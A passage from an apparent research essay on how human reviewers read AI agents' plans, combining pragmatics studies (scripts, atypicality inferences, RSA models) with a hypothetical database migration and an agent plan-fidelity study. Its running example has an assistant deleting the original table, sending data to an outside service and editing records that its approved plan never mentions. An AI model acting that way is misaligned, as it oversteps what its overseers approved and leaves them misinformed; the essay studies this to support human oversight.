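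The deletion fits none of these. The assistant could finish all four steps without it, and none of them causes it. The assistant wrote "copy", and copying leaves the originals in place. The company had asked it to *move* the records, which implies removing the originals, so the assistant could argue that the deletion is part of the task even though it isn't part of any step in the plan. But a manager who read both words would reasonably trust "copy", because it describes what the assistant is about to do.

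Whether the reviewer could have known about an unlisted action is a separate matter from how the action relates to the step. Reviewers can't classify an action they have never heard of, so they can only work out what each line of the plan must involve. This works well for parts of a step if the reviewer understands the task. It usually works for preconditions too, but an assistant with no account on the new database might create an administrator account for itself in order to log in. That is a precondition of step 1, and few managers would guess it.

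Side effects depend on facts about the particular system. An engineer who has restarted this application before could read step 3 and expect ten minutes offline, while the manager could not. Even an expert can't tell which method the author has chosen when several fit the step, so the reader assumes the usual one.

The author's choice of verb also affects which actions a step covers. If step 3 had been "switch the application over and clean up", it would arguably have included the deletion. Words such as "finalize" and "migrate" can cover almost anything, so an author who wants a step to cover an action can often just word the step more vaguely. This makes "step 2 covered it" a weak defense even when it is true.

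A fairer test is to show the line to someone with the reviewer's knowledge, ask what they expect it to involve, and see whether the action is on their list. The logins would pass, but the outside service would fail even though it was the means of carrying out step 2. The ten minutes offline would pass with the engineer but fail with the manager, whose approval the assistant was asking for.

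## Steps left out because readers expect them

Anyone who hears "Mary went to a restaurant" assumes that she ordered, ate and paid. The sentence doesn't guarantee any of this, since she could have gone in to ask for directions. But speakers leave out what normally happens, and listeners fill it in. Linguists call this stereotypical enrichment. Here the listener assumes that the unmentioned steps happened, whereas the manager took silence about the old table to mean that nothing would happen to it.

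In 1984 Laurence Horn gave each kind of reasoning its own principle. Under his Q-principle, speakers should say as much as they can, and under his R-principle, they should say no more than they must. Stephen Levinson's theory has a similar pair, which Ryzhova (2026) summarizes in *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*. Under Levinson's Q-principle, speakers should not make a statement weaker than their knowledge allows. Under his I-principle, they should say as little as necessary, and listeners fill in whatever is normal unless something counts against it.

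Grice had already noticed that the same wording can lead listeners to opposite conclusions. If they hear that a man went into "a house" yesterday, they assume the house wasn't his, but if they hear that he broke "a finger", they assume the finger was. The manager likewise drew opposite conclusions about the logins and the deletion, though the plan mentioned neither.

### Scripts

Listeners can fill in the restaurant visit because they know how such visits go. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who were trying to get computers to understand stories, used the word "script" for what people know about the usual events in a familiar activity and their order. The restaurant script includes being seated, ordering, eating and paying. Ryzhova points out that when a description of a routine activity leaves out one of the expected events, people don't usually conclude that it never took place.

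Scripts also affect what people remember. In experiments from 1979, Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner had people read short stories about routine activities and later recall them. The readers recalled actions that belonged to the script but were not in the text, and they had trouble telling which actions they had read and which they had assumed. A manager who thinks of a backup as the normal start of a migration might therefore wrongly remember, a week later, that the assistant's plan included one.

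Ryzhova also describes a 2024 experiment in which people read stories at their own pace. They slowed down at passages that made no causal sense but read on easily when a story left out a predictable event. None of the language models tested behaved like the human readers in the second case.

The backup example shows that enrichment can mislead too. On the exhaustive reading, an unlisted backup won't happen, but a manager with a script for migrations assumes that it will. If the assistant isn't going to make a backup, the manager may approve the plan because of that false assumption.

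### Which principle wins

Levinson proposed a fixed order for settling conflicts between inferences. Those from the Q-principle come first, then those from a third principle, the M-principle (M for manner), by which unusual wording signals an unusual situation, and finally those from the I-principle. For example, the restaurant script suggests that Mary finished her dinner, but if the speaker says that she ate some of it, listeners conclude that she left the rest, because the inference from "some" to "not all" overrides the script.

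The result for the database plan depends on how widely the Q-principle applies. If it covers every step the assistant could have listed, it always overrides the I-principle and again wrongly implies that the logins won't happen. Levinson avoids results like this by restricting the Q-principle to expressions that are about equally short and concern the same thing, such as "some" and "all". A list of four steps and a list of five aren't such a pair, so the Q-principle doesn't apply to the missing steps and doesn't override the I-principle.

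| Unlisted step | Q-principle applied to every missing step | I-principle alone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Logins | No logins | The assistant logs in | The assistant logs in |
| (b) Ten minutes offline | No interruption | The engineer expects it, the manager doesn't | The application goes offline |
| (c) Outside checking service | No outside service | An ordinary check on the company's machines | A sample leaves the company |
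| (d) Deletion | The old table stays | Whatever the reader thinks migrations normally do | The assistant deletes the table |

The I-principle correctly handles the logins but has trouble with the deletion. A manager who has no idea what people normally do with old tables can't fill the gap from background knowledge, so on the I-principle alone the plan conveys nothing about the table. Yet this manager would probably still conclude that the table was safe, because an assistant planning to destroy the original would surely have mentioned it. One version of Levinson's order therefore wrongly predicts that readers will think the logins won't happen, while the other doesn't explain why they rule out the deletion.

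A fixed order of principles doesn't account for how likely each step was before anyone wrote the plan, or how likely an author who intended the step would be to leave it out. An author can leave out logging in because it is certain to happen and routine, but deleting the original is neither, so an author who intended it would probably list it.

### Mentioning what everyone expects

If people leave out what is normal, mentioning it should seem odd. *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2022) tested how readers interpret such mentions. In one of its 24 stories, John comes home from the grocery store, and his roommate Susan tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers then rated how often John usually pays the cashier, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other readers answered the same question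 about the story without Susan's remark.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment at the same time, with 700 people in each. The versions differed only in how Susan mentioned the payment.

| Susan's remark | Average rating without it | Average rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

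Hearing that John had paid made people think that he paid less often. In this kind of inference, called an atypicality inference, the reader concludes that an obvious step is unusual in this case because it was mentioned. The effect was much smaller when Susan mentioned the payment without the exclamation mark or "oh yeah". Kravtchenko and Demberg note the resemblance to inferences from manner, which are in the middle of Levinson's order and also depend on how a speaker puts something.

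Two controls support this explanation. Some versions of the story began by saying that John was usually broke and often didn't pay, which made the remark informative. In the exclamation-mark experiment, the remark then hardly changed the ratings (48.0 without it and 45.7 with it). The exclamation mark also did not make every event seem rare, since the rating for buying apples stayed at about 41 or 42 after "He got some apples!"

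The researchers chose only activities that could go ahead without the step in question, which excluded cases like playing tennis without a racket, where the inference would make no sense. They also avoided the word "implicature", because the participants overheard a remark meant for someone else, and Susan may not have meant to convey anything about John's habits. A manager reading a plan is its intended reader, and so might look harder for the point of an odd line.

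### Who draws the inference

An average drop of 13 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure of John, or that some people changed their minds completely. In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) had 193 people rate the same kind of story and explain each rating. Each participant saw six stories with a redundant remark, over two sessions at least two weeks apart.

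Half of the 1,056 explanations that the researchers could classify showed an atypicality inference. One reader supposed that Mary sometimes went to restaurants just to interview people. In another 43%, participants treated the event as normal. In the remaining 7%, participants considered the inference but rejected it. One reasoned that nobody would go to a restaurant only for a drink after a long day. These participants' ratings averaged 95, so the ratings alone did not show that they had considered the inference.

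People were fairly consistent across stories. Eighty drew the inference in at least four of their six stories, and 51 took at least four of the remarks at face value or rejected the inference. The first group's average rating was 51 with the remark and 85 without it. In the second group, the remark made almost no difference. People who did better on tests of reasoning drew the inference more often, perhaps because they were better at thinking up a situation that would make the remark worth making. But people explained their ratings after giving them, so the explanations may not match what they were thinking when they rated.

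Ryzhova's later work found that these tendencies persisted over about two months, though the link with reasoning ability did not appear in every analysis. It also found only weak correlations with scalar implicatures, so a reviewer who readily takes "some" to mean "not all" may still take an obvious remark at face value. Distraction doesn't seem to affect the inference much. In three experiments in *Processing cost effects of atypicality inferences in a dual-task setup*, Ryzhova and Demberg (2023) had participants follow a moving target or remember words as a second task, and the inference was about as strong as before.

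Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, tried to explain why people differ. ACT-R is a framework for simulating human thought in which each mental step takes time. Their model first tries the literal reading, which fails when the remark is redundant. It then tries explanations, such as that Mary usually orders only drinks, until one works or time runs out. They tested the model on the 1,056 responses from the 2023 study. They set each simulated person's time limit from the real person's score on a test of pattern puzzles, and they used typicality ratings and a language model to estimate how easily each story would prompt an explanation.

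The full model correctly predicted whether someone drew the inference 57.3% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a version that treated all people and stories alike. Counting the rejected inferences, as Liu and Demberg do, people drew the inference in 56.7% of responses, so always guessing "yes" would have been almost as accurate. The study gives better evidence that readers differ than of why they differ. Individuals varied more than stories did, although the proportion of readers who drew the inference ranged from 15% for one story to 71% for another.

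### A disagreement about plain statements

A larger study, *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, October 2026), casts doubt on the third row of Kravtchenko and Demberg's results. First, 330 people in the United States judged how likely various events were. Then 575 other people rated short dialogues built from 450 sets of events. In one dialogue, a speaker reports that Anahita thanked her boss and then adds either "She meant it" or "And hey, guess what, she meant it!"

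With "hey, guess what", participants tended to conclude Anahita doesn't usually mean it. They drew this kind of inference more often when it was unflattering to the person, which the researchers call snark. But after the plain version, participants thought the event was more typical of Anahita than people who had not heard it mentioned did. Chi and colleagues suggest that the longer stories in the earlier study had primed readers to look for something unusual, because they described the characters' habits and the new dialogues did not. They also found that mentioning an unusual event made it seem more typical, whether or not the speaker emphasized it.

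Chi and colleagues put the same questions to language models in 28 configurations, using ten models from five families. Most configurations agreed poorly with people about which events were typical. Only GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on scored above 0.4 for both typical and unusual events, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Six configurations reliably produced both kinds of inference after "hey, guess what", and four of those were larger models that reasoned step by step before answering. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results are better evidence of where such failures come from than of what current systems can do.

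An earlier study that Ryzhova co-wrote in 2024 concluded that language models had script knowledge but did not treat redundant remarks as breaches of a conversational norm. Chi and colleagues found instead that this knowledge was often missing or unstable, and that many models rated the same event differently depending on whether the question came with a dialogue. For an AI reviewer, unstable knowledge is probably the more serious fault, because a reviewer that doesn't know what usually happens in an activity can't tell which steps a plan leaves out because readers will assume them.

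### When author and reviewer know different scripts

Suppose the assistant learned about migrations from teams that always delete the old table as soon as the new one works. It leaves "delete the old table" out of its plan because, like "he paid the cashier", the step seems too obvious to mention. The request to "move" the records also fits what it learned. But the manager comes from a company that keeps old tables for a month. The assistant expects the manager to understand that the table will be deleted, while the manager assumes it will stay because the plan doesn't mention deleting it.

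The manager and the assistant are both cooperating, and the assistant knows exactly what it is going to do. Neither has reason to ask, because each has filled the gap in the plan with something that seems normal. The opposite mistake is also possible. A manager who expects the assistant to delete the old table may believe that the company no longer holds a second copy of its customers' details, when it still does.

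This is an inference from the experiments, not a result of them. Kravtchenko and Demberg showed that background knowledge changes what people take for granted. Readers who knew that John was usually broke gave his paying a rating of 48, while the others gave it 86. But every reader of a given story had the same background, and the researchers deliberately chose activities on which people agree. None of these studies paired a speaker who had one script with a listener who had another. Ryzhova points out that background knowledge varies from person to person, so some readers may miss a redundancy that others notice.

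An author can avoid the problem by asking whether other competent people do the step differently. If they do, the plan needs a line about it, whether the author intends to keep the old table or delete it.

### Plans that spell out trivial steps

Suppose the assistant writes a longer plan that lists logging in to each database, opening the settings file and closing the connections, but still doesn't mention deleting the table. An assistant that lists closing a connection would hardly leave out deleting a table because it seemed too minor. The longer plan therefore gives the manager a better reason to believe that the table will stay, and it is more misleading if the assistant deletes the table anyway.

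None of these studies tested this with plans. The nearest evidence comes from Evcen and colleagues, who found that people drew conclusions about color when a speaker mentioned a color nobody had asked about. But their participants judged things of the same kind, such as a red square and a blue one, rather than comparing a trivial step with a serious one.

Listing trivial steps might also make them look unusual. Researchers have tested this, but with stories about people's habits, and their results conflict for flat statements, the form most plans use. After a plain mention of an activity, Kravtchenko and Demberg found a drop of about five points in how usual readers rated it, while Chi and colleagues found the opposite. A plain line about logging in would probably have little effect. Logging in is also like the tennis racket, since no migration can happen without it. If the line read "Important: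 log in to both databases first!", the manager could not conclude that migrations usually skip the logins, but might wonder whether access was a problem. That suspicion should be weaker in a plan that lists everything, because the manager can attribute the line to thoroughness.

Steps that are usual but not strictly necessary are closer to what the experiments tested. For example, a plan might say "keep the old table until the copy has been checked". This line would have little point if the table were staying for good, so an alert manager might suspect that the assistant will delete it afterwards. The assistant might even think it had disclosed the deletion. But only half of the explanations that Ryzhova and colleagues classified showed an atypicality inference that the reader accepted, and their stories used exclamation marks. An author who relies on a hint like this should expect many reviewers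 to miss it.

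## A probability model of what silence conveys

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework assigns probabilities to how likely a step is and how likely an author is to leave it out, both of which a fixed order of principles ignores. Its originators, Goodman and Frank, describe it in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* as a quantitative way to capture intuitions about how people understand language in context. In older theories an implicature either arises or does not, whereas in RSA the reader ends up more or less confident. The question is then how much the plan's silence should change the manager's belief about the old table.

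### Three layers of reasoning

RSA starts with an imaginary literal listener, who discards the situations that the words rule out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The next layer is a speaker who knows the facts and chooses what to tell the literal listener, weighing how strongly each possible message would make that listener believe the truth against the effort of producing it. The top layer is a pragmatic listener, who hears the message and works out which situation would have led such a speaker to choose it.

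The formulas below follow *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022). In them, w is a situation, u is a message, P(w) is the listener's belief in w before hearing anything (the prior), and c(u) is the cost of u.

$$L_0(w\mid u)=\frac{P(w)}{P(u\text{ is true})}\ \text{ if } u \text{ is true in } w,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$S_1(u\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda[\log L_0(w\mid u)-c(u)]\big)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\big(\lambda[\log L_0(w\mid u')-c(u')]\big)}$$

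$$L_1(w\mid u)=\frac{P(w)\,S_1(u\mid w)}{\sum_{w'}P(w')\,S_1(u\mid w')}$$

The number λ, called rationality, controls how reliably the speaker picks the best message. At 0 the speaker chooses at random, and as λ grows the speaker comes to pick the best message every time. Cost is a deliberately broad term, and *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) lists length, complexity and the difficulty of finding the words among the things it can stand for.

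In Degen's example, a listener starts out thinking Alex is equally likely to have eaten none, one, two, three or all four of the cookies on a plate. "Alex ate some of the cookies" rules out only "none", so the literal listener gives "all four" a 25% chance. With free messages and λ = 1, a speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. The pragmatic listener takes this into account and lowers the chance of "all four" after "some" to about 6%, which is how RSA models the inference from "some" to "not all".

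### Step (d) in numbers

The assistant can send the bare four-line list, the list plus "delete the old table", or the list plus "do not delete the old table". If λ is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the assistant's chance of choosing a message is proportional to L₀ times a weight for length, which is 1 for the bare list and 0.5 for each longer version. Either longer version leaves the literal listener certain, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The bare list is true in both cases, so its score in each case is the probability the manager already gave that case.

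| | Manager starts at 20% for deletion | Manager starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bare list if the assistant will delete | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.643 |
| Chance of the bare list if it will not | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.167 |
| Deletion and a bare list | 0.2 × 0.286 = 0.057 | 0.9 × 0.643 = 0.579 |
| No deletion and a bare list | 0.8 × 0.615 = 0.492 | 0.1 × 0.167 = 0.017 |
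| Manager's belief in deletion after the bare list | 0.057 / (0.057 + 0.492) = 0.104 | 0.579 / (0.579 + 0.017) = 0.972 |

In the left-hand column, silence lowers the manager's belief in a deletion from 20% to about 10%. This is a milder form of implied completeness than the exhaustive reading, which would lower it to zero.

In the right-hand column, silence makes the manager *more* confident that the assistant will delete the table, because the manager already expects a deletion. Cremers and colleagues call this anti-exhaustivity. If the assistant was going to keep the table, a bare list would mislead the manager, so five times out of six the assistant would add "do not delete". If it was going to delete the table, it would have much less reason to add anything, since the manager would already be close to the right belief. The missing "do not delete" line is therefore stronger evidence for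 deletion than the missing "delete" line is against it.

The changeover comes at exactly 50%, where the bare list tells the manager nothing. Cremers and colleagues prove the general condition: the bare message raises belief in the unmentioned thing whenever

$$\log P(\text{deletion})-\log P(\text{no deletion})>c(\text{"do not delete"})-c(\text{"delete"})$$

With equal costs, the right-hand side is zero. This is the symmetry problem again, because only the manager's expectations favor one extra line over the other. If the "do not delete" line were twice as costly (a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5), the changeover would move up to two-thirds. Higher rationality strengthens both effects without moving the changeover. With λ = 3 and the same underlying costs, 20% falls to about 2% and 90% rises to about 99.9%.

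The same rule also works for the logins. If the manager is 99.9% sure that a migration involves logging in, they become slightly more sure after reading the bare list. So one formula covers both omissions that readers fill in (stereotypical enrichment) and omissions they take as denials, without ranking principles. It is still unclear whether people follow the formula when the unmentioned thing is likely but not certain.

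### Sandwiches and soup

Cremers and colleagues tested this with 446 people who passed an attention check. In their scenario, Alex is buying a sandwich that the shop also sells in a lunch deal with soup. The price of the deal varied from $12, which made the soup free, to $19, which saved a dollar. Participants first rated how likely Alex was to take the soup, and their ratings averaged 70%. About half then read Alex's own account of what she had ordered and rated that likelihood again, with their first rating still on the screen. The others learned what Alex had bought and typed what she would say to someone who asked.

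Anti-exhaustive readings did not appear. Of 147 ratings made after Alex answered "The sandwich", only 15 were higher than the same person's first rating. Those came mostly from people who had started low, where a carelessly placed slider is more likely to land too high, whereas the baseline model predicts increases mostly from people who started high. Expectations still mattered, since each ten-point rise in someone's first rating went with a rise of about five points in the second.

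The typed answers were more one-sided. When Alex had bought both, all 72 usable answers mentioned the soup, however cheap it was. The baseline assistant facing a manager at 90% would leave out the deletion 64% of the time. When Alex had bought only the sandwich, people were somewhat more likely to type something like "just the sandwich" if they had thought the soup likely, which the model does predict.

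The listeners' judgments in the experiment don't match the speakers' behavior. If nobody who bought soup ever says only "the sandwich", a listener who understood this would conclude from "the sandwich" that there was no soup, whatever the price. The listeners in the experiment gave soup a probability well above zero, and the price influenced their estimates. Cremers and colleagues conclude that speakers and listeners can't both be rational and well informed about each other. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues had already raised a related doubt about the simple games that made RSA popular, in which a listener guesses which object a speaker means. Across three experiments, they found only modest evidence that listeners did anything beyond combining literal meaning with prior expectations.

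### Repairing the model

Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, found a similar failure with "some". Someone throws 15 marbles into a pool and a witness reports, "Some of the marbles sank." Since marbles nearly always sink, the baseline model predicts that listeners will conclude that all of them sank. But across 90 such events, listeners mostly concluded that not all of the objects were affected. Moving the prior for "all" from 0 to 100% would have raised their final belief in "all" by only about six percentage points. When the witness instead said something uninformative, such as "Typical", listeners' answers followed the prior closely, so they still knew how marbles behave.

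To repair the model, Degen and colleagues proposed letting the listener suspect that the situation is abnormal, perhaps with hollow marbles, and replace the usual prior with one that treats every outcome as equally likely. This "wonky world" model fits much better, and when the researchers asked 60 more people whether the objects were normal, the answers closely matched its predictions. Cremers and colleagues object that the fitted version is not properly Bayesian because it gives listeners a prior quite different from the one Degen and colleagues measured. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, adds the possibility that the listener revises their opinion of the speaker's rationality. A manager who notices that a plan omits something obvious might likewise wonder whether this company does things differently or the assistant is careless.

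Other variants make the message ambiguous. "The sandwich" can have its plain meaning or mean "only the sandwich", as in the grammatical account, which adds a silent "only". In the supervaluationist model, the speaker avoids any message that would be false on either reading, as long as the difference between the readings matters to the question under discussion. The listener, who isn't sure which question the speaker is answering, concludes either that there was no soup or that the speaker thought soup was irrelevant.

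Cremers and colleagues fitted nine models to the data from both tasks. The table shows five of them, using the better version where a model had two. The scores are Akaike information criteria, which measure how badly a model fits and add a penalty for each adjustable setting, so lower is better.

| Model | Has an "only" reading? | Score, any costs allowed | Score, equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationist | Yes | 492 | 514 |
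| Lexical intentions (speaker has one reading in mind) | Yes | 551 | 555 |
| Wonky world | No | 492 | 591 |
| Lexical uncertainty (listener unsure of the reading) | Yes | 593 | 591 |
| Baseline | No | 659 | 674 |

The column with any costs allowed makes the models without an "only" reading look better than they should. These models avoided anti-exhaustivity with a high cost for "just the sandwich" and zero cost for "the sandwich and the soup", although participants' typed versions of the two averaged almost the same length, about 36 characters. Equal costs are also the natural assumption for the plan's two possible extra lines.

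Cremers and colleagues recommend building the exhaustive reading into the meaning of sentences and keeping the trade-off between information and cost to explain how people choose their words. Their evidence is decent but not conclusive, partly because they added the equal-cost comparison after seeing the results. In the comparison they had planned, the wonky world model, which has no silent "only", tied for first. Spector (2025), in *An alternative to Presuppositional Exhaustification*, has since argued that the supervaluationist approach can replace a more elaborate version of the silent "only" that other linguists use.

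Its formula gives different results for step (d). Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the plan is meant to settle what happens to the old table, gives the plain and "only" readings equal weight, and keeps the earlier costs. A manager who starts at 20% still falls to about 10%, but one who starts at 90% now falls to about 84% instead of rising to 97%. Belief in the logins stays at almost exactly 99.9%, because a manager that sure of the logins will assume the plan wasn't meant to cover them.

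### Does the prior matter at all?

Schreiber and Onea (2021), in *Are Narrow Focus Exhaustivity Inferences Bayesian Inferences?*, doubt that repairs of this kind are enough. In their stories, Kevin has spent time with some friends, for instance at a Halloween dinner. A colleague asks which of them dressed up as a superhero, and Kevin names one. Participants then judged how likely it was that only this friend had done so.

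In the baseline model, each friend has the same independent chance of dressing up, so confidence that nobody else did should shrink by the same factor with every friend added. There was no such decline in the second experiment, which used two sliders throughout. The first experiment, with groups of two, three and four, seemed to show a decline, but it gave participants a separate slider for every combination of friends, so larger groups meant more sliders. Participants set the slider for "only this friend" at about 0.9 whatever the size of the group, and its share of the total fell only because there were more sliders.

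That experiment also varied what Kevin's friends usually did. For groups of two, some stories said that all of his friends usually dressed up, others that some did or that none did. Across these stories, people's prior belief that only the named friend had dressed up ranged from about 30% to 73%. Using settings from their first experiment, Schreiber and Onea calculated that RSA listeners should end with beliefs of roughly 61%, 85% and 95%. The observed averages for the three kinds of story all fell between 80% and 86% and did not differ significantly.

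Their objection applies beyond RSA. It assumes only that listeners update their beliefs on evidence by Bayes' theorem, and that the more firmly a listener expects one friend, the less likely a speaker who knows of two is to name just one. Under those assumptions, a higher prior must produce a higher final belief. Schreiber and Onea consider whether people were neglecting background rates, a well-known habit, but the participants who judged the priors saw very similar stories and didn't neglect the rates. They suggest that the inference may once have been Bayesian and has since become a convention, or that people use a simpler rule of thumb.

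Besides theory, the studies disagree about how strongly priors affect interpretation. The slope that Cremers and colleagues measured would turn a 43-point spread in priors into a spread of about 21 points, but Schreiber and Onea found a spread of six. Cremers and colleagues also cite a 2019 thesis by Javangula that found an even steeper slope. One likely reason for the gap between the first two studies is that Cremers and colleagues' participants rated the soup twice with the first rating in view, which invites people to adjust from it, while Schreiber and Onea used separate groups for the two judgments. So readers may rely quite a lot on their expectations when something brings them to mind and very little otherwise.

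### What this supports for plans

In theory, the manager should infer less from silence when lines are harder to add. If each added line had a cost weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the plan has to fit into a phone notification, the bare list would lower the manager's belief in deletion only from 20% to about 16%. Readers may not make this adjustment. In a pilot study, Schreiber and Onea lengthened the names, which made it harder to mention another friend, and detected no effect.

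The number of possible unlisted steps should also matter. A manager who is 90% sure that each of ten such steps won't happen, and treats them as independent, should be only about 35% sure that none will. If people respond to many possible steps as they responded to groups of friends, they will stay about as confident as they were about a single step. The experiment tested at most four friends, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that readers will be overconfident about plans that could leave out the most steps.

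How likely the manager already thinks a step is should matter most. An assistant that reasons like the baseline speaker will leave out the deletion when it thinks the manager expects one, and the evidence is a fairly clear reason not to. People answering a question about lunch didn't leave out what they thought the listener expected, and people hearing the answer didn't take silence as confirmation. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) applies RSA to AI systems that send alerts under a fixed limit on how much they can say. Its models predict the largest gain for the listener who already knows most, because that listener can best fill in what an alert omits. Relying on the manager to do the same for a plan awaiting approval is risky, because the assistant has to guess what the manager knows.

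The baseline model also has no term for harm. It treats a deletion and a harmless restart of a logging service identically if they are equally likely and take equal effort to mention, so its 10% doesn't show whether that risk is acceptable. It also assumes that the author knows the facts and wants the manager to believe them, so an author with something to hide needs a separate calculation. Even with an honest author, estimates vary widely when a manager who thought a deletion 90% likely reads a plan without one, though the manager could settle the matter by asking the assistant. The baseline model would put the chance of a deletion at 97%, the supervaluationist model at 84%, and a reader who ignored the prior, like those in the Halloween stories, might put it below 20%.

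## What the author knows about what will happen

When Alex told people what she had ordered for lunch, she knew what was in the bag. An assistant planning a migration often doesn't know whether the application will go offline during step 3, because that depends on how someone else set it up, perhaps years ago. When the author doesn't know, the competence assumption fails, and the reader can't conclude that an unmentioned step won't happen.

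### Laura and the letters

In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) tested whether listeners consider what a speaker knows. They extended the RSA model to cover speakers who may have seen only some of the facts and who avoid any message that might be false. In one story, letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks, and three letters arrive today. If Laura has opened two and found a check in each, she can't say that all three contain checks, because the third might not. The most she can say is "some", whatever the third letter contains. A listener who knows how many she has opened should not take "some" to mean "not all".

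Fifty people recruited online read stories such as one in which Laura receives three letters, then phones to say how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks inside. Before and after the call, participants bet $100, divided among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet much less on three checks than on two, although such letters almost always contained checks. When she had looked at only one or two, they did not reliably favor two over three, so they no longer took "some" to mean "not all".

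In a second experiment, with another 50 people, Laura looked at two of the three letters and said that one of the letters had a check inside. Participants bet less on three checks than on one, but not reliably less on two than on one. This is a sensible reading, since one of the letters she opened must be empty and the unopened letter may or may not contain a check.

A plan's author may know only part of what will happen. Suppose three applications read the customer records, the assistant has inspected two of them, and its plan includes restarting one of those two. A manager who knows which two the assistant inspected can infer that the other inspected application will stay up, but can infer nothing about the third. A list of steps alone doesn't show which applications the assistant inspected.

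Participants also bet on whether Laura knew exactly how many letters held checks. They put $93 on "yes" when she had looked at all three. But they put $27 on "yes" when she said she had looked at only one, and $35 when she had looked at two. Some people presumably thought she had found out another way. Goodman and Stuhlmüller excluded responses that put less than $70 on the expected answer, which left 32 of the 50 responses for one letter and 29 for two. The result after these exclusions therefore describes people who accepted that Laura didn't know. Reviewers may likewise credit an AI system with knowledge that it has told them it lacks.

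Readers seem to take the speaker's knowledge into account very quickly. "Some squirrels hibernate" can imply that not all do, or only that the speaker isn't sure about the rest. In *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (Bergen and Grodner, 2012), people read sentences containing "some" at their own pace, in contexts where the speaker either should have known whether "all" was true or merely might have known. This difference affected the inference immediately, but it had no effect when the speaker stated the same meaning literally. If that carries over to plans, a manager who reads "I will do only these four things" may be less likely to ask how the assistant could know than one who infers the same thing from a list of four steps.

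These results bear on the dispute over the silent "only". Goodman and Stuhlmüller argue that their results count against theories that place the inference in a separate language module, because such a module would have no information about how many letters Laura had opened. That is a fair point against a strict version of the theory, but a defender could reply that listeners use what they know about Laura to decide whether her sentence contains the silent "only".

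### The missing pears

People may innocently leave something out because they don't know it or because they are unable to say it. Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou, in *Pragmatics and social meaning*, studied how people understand native and non-native speakers who say less than they could. In one task, someone who has looked in a refrigerator mentions the bananas and apples but not the pears. Participants wrote down why they thought the speaker had left the pears out. According to Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often when the speaker was non-native.

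This speaker has looked in the refrigerator, so "inability" here probably means something like not knowing the English word for pears. Someone who doesn't mention a fact may not know it, may be unable to put it into words or may have chosen to leave it out, and listeners use what they know about the person to decide which. An AI system that writes fluent English has the words, so if it leaves out something important, it either didn't know it or had some reason, honest or otherwise, for omitting it.

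Wu and Cai's model of conversation separates how reliably a person's words match what they mean from how knowledgeable the listener takes them to be. They conjecture that what people think of as a single scale of linguistic competence mixes the two. Someone speaking a second language may choose words unreliably but know the subject well. An AI agent on its first day with a company's servers writes polished sentences but knows very little about the system. A manager who judges the agent's knowledge by its prose will read too much into the steps its plan leaves out.

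Listeners seem to judge speakers by their manner. Wu and Cai describe an eye-tracking experiment from 2011 in which people heard instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally take "tall" to imply that there is also a short cup, and they look at the tall one sooner if there is. They showed no sign of this inference when the researchers had introduced the speaker as having an impairment that affects language and the speaker mislabeled objects and kept adding needless detail. In a later experiment, the speaker's errors alone were enough to stop the inference. By analogy, a reviewer might stop drawing conclusions from what a plan omits if the agent gets file names wrong, but keep drawing them if the agent writes well and has inspected nothing.

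### Plans as forecasts

An AI agent usually writes its plan before it has inspected everything the work will touch, and it changes course when it meets an obstacle. Suppose the new database rejects some customer records because their dates are badly formatted. The assistant may decide to edit those records, although its plan doesn't mention editing. When it wrote the plan, it had neither intended to edit anything nor ruled it out. Move 5 in the manager's reasoning, "The assistant knows what it is going to do", is then false even about the assistant's own decisions, and the plan is a forecast of its behavior.

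In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents follow a plan. They analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit and run code, on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agents' instructions contained a standard four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers also tried seven variations, including no plan and plans with a phase added, removed or moved. The agents did not write these plans, and no user approved them.

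A program sorted each action into a phase, and on a sample of 320 actions it agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators. Liu and colleagues then scored each run on the share of planned phases that the agent performed, on whether they came in the right order, and on what they call plan phase fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{phases in the plan}}{\text{phases in the plan}+\text{other kinds of phase that occurred}}$$

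The overall score is the geometric mean of all three. If the deletion is the only unlisted kind of step in the database migration, the assistant would get 1 for performing its four steps, 1 for their order and 4/5 = 0.8 for fidelity, for an overall score of about 0.93. The measure shows how often agents depart from a plan but not how much the departures matter, so the score would be the same if the extra step were a backup, or if the assistant deleted fifty tables instead of one. Using the outside checking service might not lower the score, since a classifier could easily count it as part of checking the copy.

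The table gives average fidelity for three of the plan variations, in runs where the agent fixed the bug.

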